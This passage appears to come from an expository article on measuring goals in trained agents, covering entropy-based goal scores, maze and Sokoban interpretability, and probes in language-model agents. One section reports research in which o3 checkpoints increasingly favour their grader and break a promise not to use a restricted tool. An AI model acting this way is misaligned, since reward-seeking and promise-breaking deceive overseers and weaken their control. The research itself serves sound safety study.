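MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In one example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. When there are several decisions, their scores are added.

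Suppose the delivery robot faces a junction with the dock on one side and the delivery point on the other, and chooses the dock 80% of the time. The goal of reaching the dock then scores 0.19. The goal of reaching the delivery point also scores 0.19, because the formula allows $\beta$ to be negative, which describes a robot that avoids the delivery point and so makes the same turns. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that would give the delivery point −0.19 instead.

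In the training buildings, where the dock and the delivery point were together, both goals would get the same high score, so the measure can't replace the engineer's experiment. It is still useful when the results are mixed.

An agent can score highly for a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies on a small grid with a cliff, where reaching any square in a goal region earned 10 points. As they enlarged the region, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, because success became easier and so gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they searched automatically for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

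The result also depends on what is measured. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same state gets a perfect score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, but that goal doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. If the robot's real target is something nobody thought to include, such as the green light, its score may be misleadingly low.

Another difficulty is distinguishing a goal from the steps towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through certain intermediate outcomes, it scores at least as high for those outcomes as for the target. For example, if the robot can reach a nurse only by going through the ward door, the measure can't show that the robot's goal is to reach the nurse rather than the door.

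The calculation requires an environment in which researchers can run other policies, and it may be impractical for large problems. It also covers only the situations the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them to different places.

#### Goal or fixed reaction

Langosco and colleagues ask a related question, which is whether an agent's path $\tau$ looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the product of fixed reactions. They average over many possible goals $R$ and many possible rules $d$, weighted by how plausible each is in advance:

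$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The test used a 20 by 20 grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. A "device" reacted only to the kind of square in front of it. The paths came from policies written by hand to imitate different failures. A lower number in the middle columns means a better prediction.

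| Behaviour after a change | Goals, $-\log p$ | Fixed reactions, $-\log p$ | Probability of having a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |

The calculation correctly classifies going to the old position as pursuing a wrong goal rather than as incompetence. But Langosco and colleagues concede that outside small grids, the possible goals and their prior probabilities are hard to list, and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

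### Testing whether o3 follows its grader

Unlike a CoinRun agent, which sees only the game, a language model has read a great deal about how developers train language models. It could therefore acquire the unusual goal of doing whatever it believes is rewarded by its *grader*, the process that scores its answers. This is called *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that wants to do the task. Similarly, the delivery robot's two candidate goals produce the same behaviour while the dock is beside the delivery point.

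In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two goals by changing what a model believed. They used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

They trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such statements as a test. The documents never described how an AI model responded, so the model had no response to imitate.

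The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and then adopts it, the model may have concluded that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

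They therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please on a set of short programming tasks. In an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the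 unmodified model.

Across 14 coding tests, the saved versions of o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while differences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, a model promised its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
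|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only those results would naturally have attributed them to the model's honesty, and would have badly mispredicted what it would do under a different grader.

The designer of the dock-seeking robot is wrong to explain the robot's behaviour by its reward. For a reward-seeking model, the reward is much closer to the acquired goal, but the model can be mistaken about what the grader rewards, and the grader may reward something the developers never intended. An explanation of a reward-seeking model therefore has to include the model's beliefs about the reward.

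Højmark and colleagues claim only that the results hold for the situations they tested. The invented documents may also have had side effects, because whichever belief they taught, the early version broke its promise less often than before the extra training. Perhaps the documents drew attention to honesty. The measure also doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

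The result may not extend to other models. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

#### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Reward-seeking, which means working out what earns reward and doing it, is reinforced in every environment, while a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* reached a similar prediction with a simpler model, in which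 enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first.

Varied training removes a substitute goal only if that goal sometimes fails to earn reward. This explains the apparent contradiction with CoinRun, where more varied training improved the agent's goal. When the coin is moved in a few levels, running to the right earns less reward. Doing what the grader rewards earns reward in every environment, provided the model correctly predicts what the grader rewards, so varying the environment does not remove that goal.

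The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run. A direct test would compare runs with the same amount of computation but different amounts of variety.

### Whether a goal is only a summary

A sceptic could reply that attributing a goal to an agent merely summarises its behaviour, and that saying the CoinRun agent runs right because its goal is to move right adds nothing to the observation that it runs right. The definitions allow this objection. Langosco and colleagues require only that an agent *appears* to optimise a different reward, and on Dennett's view, useful prediction is enough to justify attributing a goal. MacDermott and colleagues also note that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can choose the function to fit.

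The objection is strongest for goals that restate the action. It is weaker for the agent that sought the top right corner, because each new maze required a different series of turns, which the goal predicted and a list of earlier turns would not have. Goals inferred in this way can also turn out to be false. For example, the permeable wall showed that the agent's goal was not to reach the wall. If the porter learns that the robot seeks docks, he knows where to look for it after someone moves the dock, which he could not have learned from the reward function.

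Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, and its behaviour changed as a result. This is evidence about what caused the behaviour, which a summary of past behaviour would not provide.

The sceptic is still right that a successful prediction doesn't reveal how the agent produces its behaviour. The delivery robot's network might represent the dock and steer towards it, or it might contain many separate reactions to corridors and signs that usually end at a dock. During training, it may have responded to the dock and the delivery point as a single object, so that there was no answer to which one it was seeking until someone moved them apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the network could show which variables an agent's behaviour is directed at, and that this would be more reliable when the agent's surroundings change.

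## Looking for goals and plans inside the network

Researchers with access to the delivery robot's network can check whether it stores the dock's location or only has separate reactions that usually lead there. Each camera image produces *activations*, the numbers that the network's units compute and pass from layer to layer. Researchers use probes and interventions to link these numbers to things people can name.

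### Probes and interventions

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one fact from the activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the robot's network contains the direction of the dock. She records the activations $g$ at thousands of moments, labels each recording with the true direction, and fits a list of weights $w_k$ for each direction $k$. For a new recording, the probe picks the direction with the highest score:

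$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

If the probe does well, the activations contain the dock's direction, but the robot may not use it. The camera image shows the dock, so information about its direction may pass through the early layers even if later layers don't use it. A powerful probe could also compute the direction itself, so researchers often compare it with a probe that reads the raw input. The probe's label can also be misleading, because the dock stands beside the delivery point in the training buildings, so a probe for one would also work as a probe for the other.

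An *intervention* changes the activations while the camera image stays the same. For example, the engineer could add the probe's weights for "left":

$$g' = g + w_{\text{left}}$$

If the robot was about to turn right and now turns left, the change affected its choice. She could also set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations recorded from another image (patching).

Interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range the network normally produces. This can activate pathways that are normally inactive, so the intervention may produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. An equally large edit in a random direction is a useful control.

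### Cheese channels in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

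The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the dividing point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the dividing point to the cheese. The straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although it doesn't affect how far the agent has to walk.

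About halfway through the network, each maze produces 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye, without a probe, and found 11 in which the high activations moved with the cheese.

They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred action at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's position, but they must also carry some other information.

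The researchers could often redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set a single activation in one channel to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the corner.

To measure their control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path. In 13 by 13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a less direct route. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways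 of tracking cheese.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations in this part of the network with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to seek cheese. This suggests that the difference mostly represents where the cheese is, rather than how strongly the agent is drawn to it.

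### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent's activations form grids that match the board. Its three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*.

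For every square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". They labelled the squares by recording complete games. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

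"Never" was the right answer for most squares, so the researchers used a score that gives each possible answer equal weight (macro F1). Probes applied to the network scored far higher than probes applied to the board. The researchers drew the answers as arrows, which usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although each answer was based on only one square. Some plans had gaps or other flaws.

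The agent's plans improved with extra computing steps. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra steps, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. In some games, the agent appeared to abandon an impossible route and form a longer one. During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage when the probes began to detect good plans.

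For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random edits | Agent pushes a box along the long route | Same, with random edits |
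|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans clearly influence behaviour, but these levels were fairly easy. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) argues that most of them don't require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on hard levels that an agent can't solve greedily.

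Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design without relying on probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found 59 that store the future paths of the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

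The researchers also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing either the path channels or the directions found by earlier probes:

| Plan edited | Success using path channels | Success using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

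The network's weights build a plan by starting short path segments at the boxes and targets and extending them from both ends, one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another route can develop. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. When the researchers made the values at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 by 40 level.

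### Whether a model-free agent can do more than repeat habits

The Sokoban results are strong evidence against the general claim that an agent trained without a model learns only habits. "Model-free" describes only the training method. The Sokoban agent learned part of a model, since its weights represent where a push leads and which squares block it. Bush and colleagues show examples of the agent changing its plans when walls appear or disappear, unlike the Q-learning robot at the locked door.

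The agent might still fail the devaluation test. Its plans start at the targets because its weights respond to how targets look. If targets stopped earning points, those weights would stay the same until further training changed them. Until then, the agent could still adapt how it got boxes to the targets, but it would probably keep pushing them there even though this no longer earned points.

It is also unclear how common such planning is. The agent's grid-shaped memory and repeated ticks suit Sokoban well. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

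A network can also contain a plan that doesn't determine its action. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the chess network Leela on puzzles that require looking ahead. Disrupting the activations for the destination square of Leela's second move had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. When that happens, an explanation that cites the plan gives the wrong reason for the move.

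### Language models and other larger agents

Researchers have recently applied these tools to language models that act as agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b move through grids to a goal square. A nonlinear probe identified what was in each cell with roughly 70–76% accuracy, while a linear probe was 39.1% accurate on the grids where the nonlinear probe did best. Another probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, but it rarely predicted a sequence of five moves correctly.

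The model's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. They were also optimal on the real grid about 87% of the time, which weakens the first figure as evidence that the map guides the model. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes read the map had no effect. Only patching all layers at once changed the model's choices.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested interventions on the same model in more detail. From the activations for its last 12 reasoning tokens, a probe could predict fairly well how strongly the model favoured one action over the others. Changing the action was much harder:

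| Intervention | Model switches to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that action | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace all activations for those 12 tokens | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence saying that the second-choice action is correct | 62.5–100% |

The added sentence worked least often when the model already strongly favoured another action. The comparison between probe and intervention isn't exact, because the probe measured how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change which action it chose. Okcu and colleagues also caution that other edits might work better.

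The model typically settled on an action about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where it explicitly committed to an action in writing, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. This delay matters for anyone who uses the written reasoning to explain the model's decisions.

Results may depend on what researchers look for and where they intervene. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models represent a future behaviour separately from behaviour already present in the text, and that steering works better when it targets the representation of the future behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate agents that visited coloured locations in a certain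 order. They could decode the current subgoal with probes from the middle layers through to the last, but edits to the middle layers controlled it best. By switching between edits, they made the networks visit locations in new orders and complete longer sequences than in training.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest effect in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly, then selected the 1% of units in a layer that mattered most to the probe. Setting these units to zero, one layer at a time, reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested. When the same number of random units were set to zero instead, accuracy was 74.6%.

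Removing the units mostly damaged reasoning. In one layer, it cut accuracy on a second mathematics test from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed results on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected units may simply have unusually large activations. Even if the units represent expected success, they resemble a value estimate and don't show what the model is trying to achieve.

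### Target, plan or objective

A network could contain a target, a plan or an objective, and different experiments are needed to identify each one.

| What the network contains | Example in the delivery robot | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A target | The location of the dock | Editing the location sends the robot there from new starting points |
| A plan | Turn left, go straight on, then turn right | Editing a later step also changes the steps that prepare for it |
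| An objective | What makes the robot choose the dock over the delivery point | Editing it changes which places the robot chooses in new buildings |

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a similar test for plans in language models. To count as a plan, a representation must cause a later word and shape the words before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". They find that the ability to plan grows with model size, but even their larger models seldom plan far ahead.

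The cheese channels represent a target, but they don't explain why the agent chooses the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. Mini and colleagues came closer to finding an objective when they compared the network's activations in a maze with a path to the extreme top-right corner and in the same maze without one. Adding the difference to the network's activations made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and they suggest that this raises the corner's priority. But subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, as it should have if the difference simply represented that priority.

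The Sokoban agent has plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it also has an objective. They call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. In their view, the activations along a path act as a value that determines which route the agent takes. This value differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 points for every step. The activations don't record a path's length, and the agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

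This is good evidence about how the agent chooses between routes, but all targets in Sokoban are worth the same, so the agent never has to learn which targets are more valuable. A better test would use two kinds of target with different rewards. If one edit made the agent prefer the less valuable kind on many new boards, the researchers would have found something much closer to an objective.

For the delivery robot, an engineer could look for an edit to the network that acts like a higher slip penalty. Raising the penalty from 8 to 20 should lower the highest risk the robot accepts from 37.5% to 15% when the short route saves three steps, and from 75% to 30% when it saves six. An edit that just made the robot turn left wouldn't produce this pattern.

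However, an edit that made the robot overestimate every risk by a factor of 2.5 would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the engineer could use a floor where the robot always slips and already expects to, with a dry route that takes ten extra steps. The robot can't overestimate a risk of 100%, so it would still cross if the penalty were 8 but go round if it were 20.
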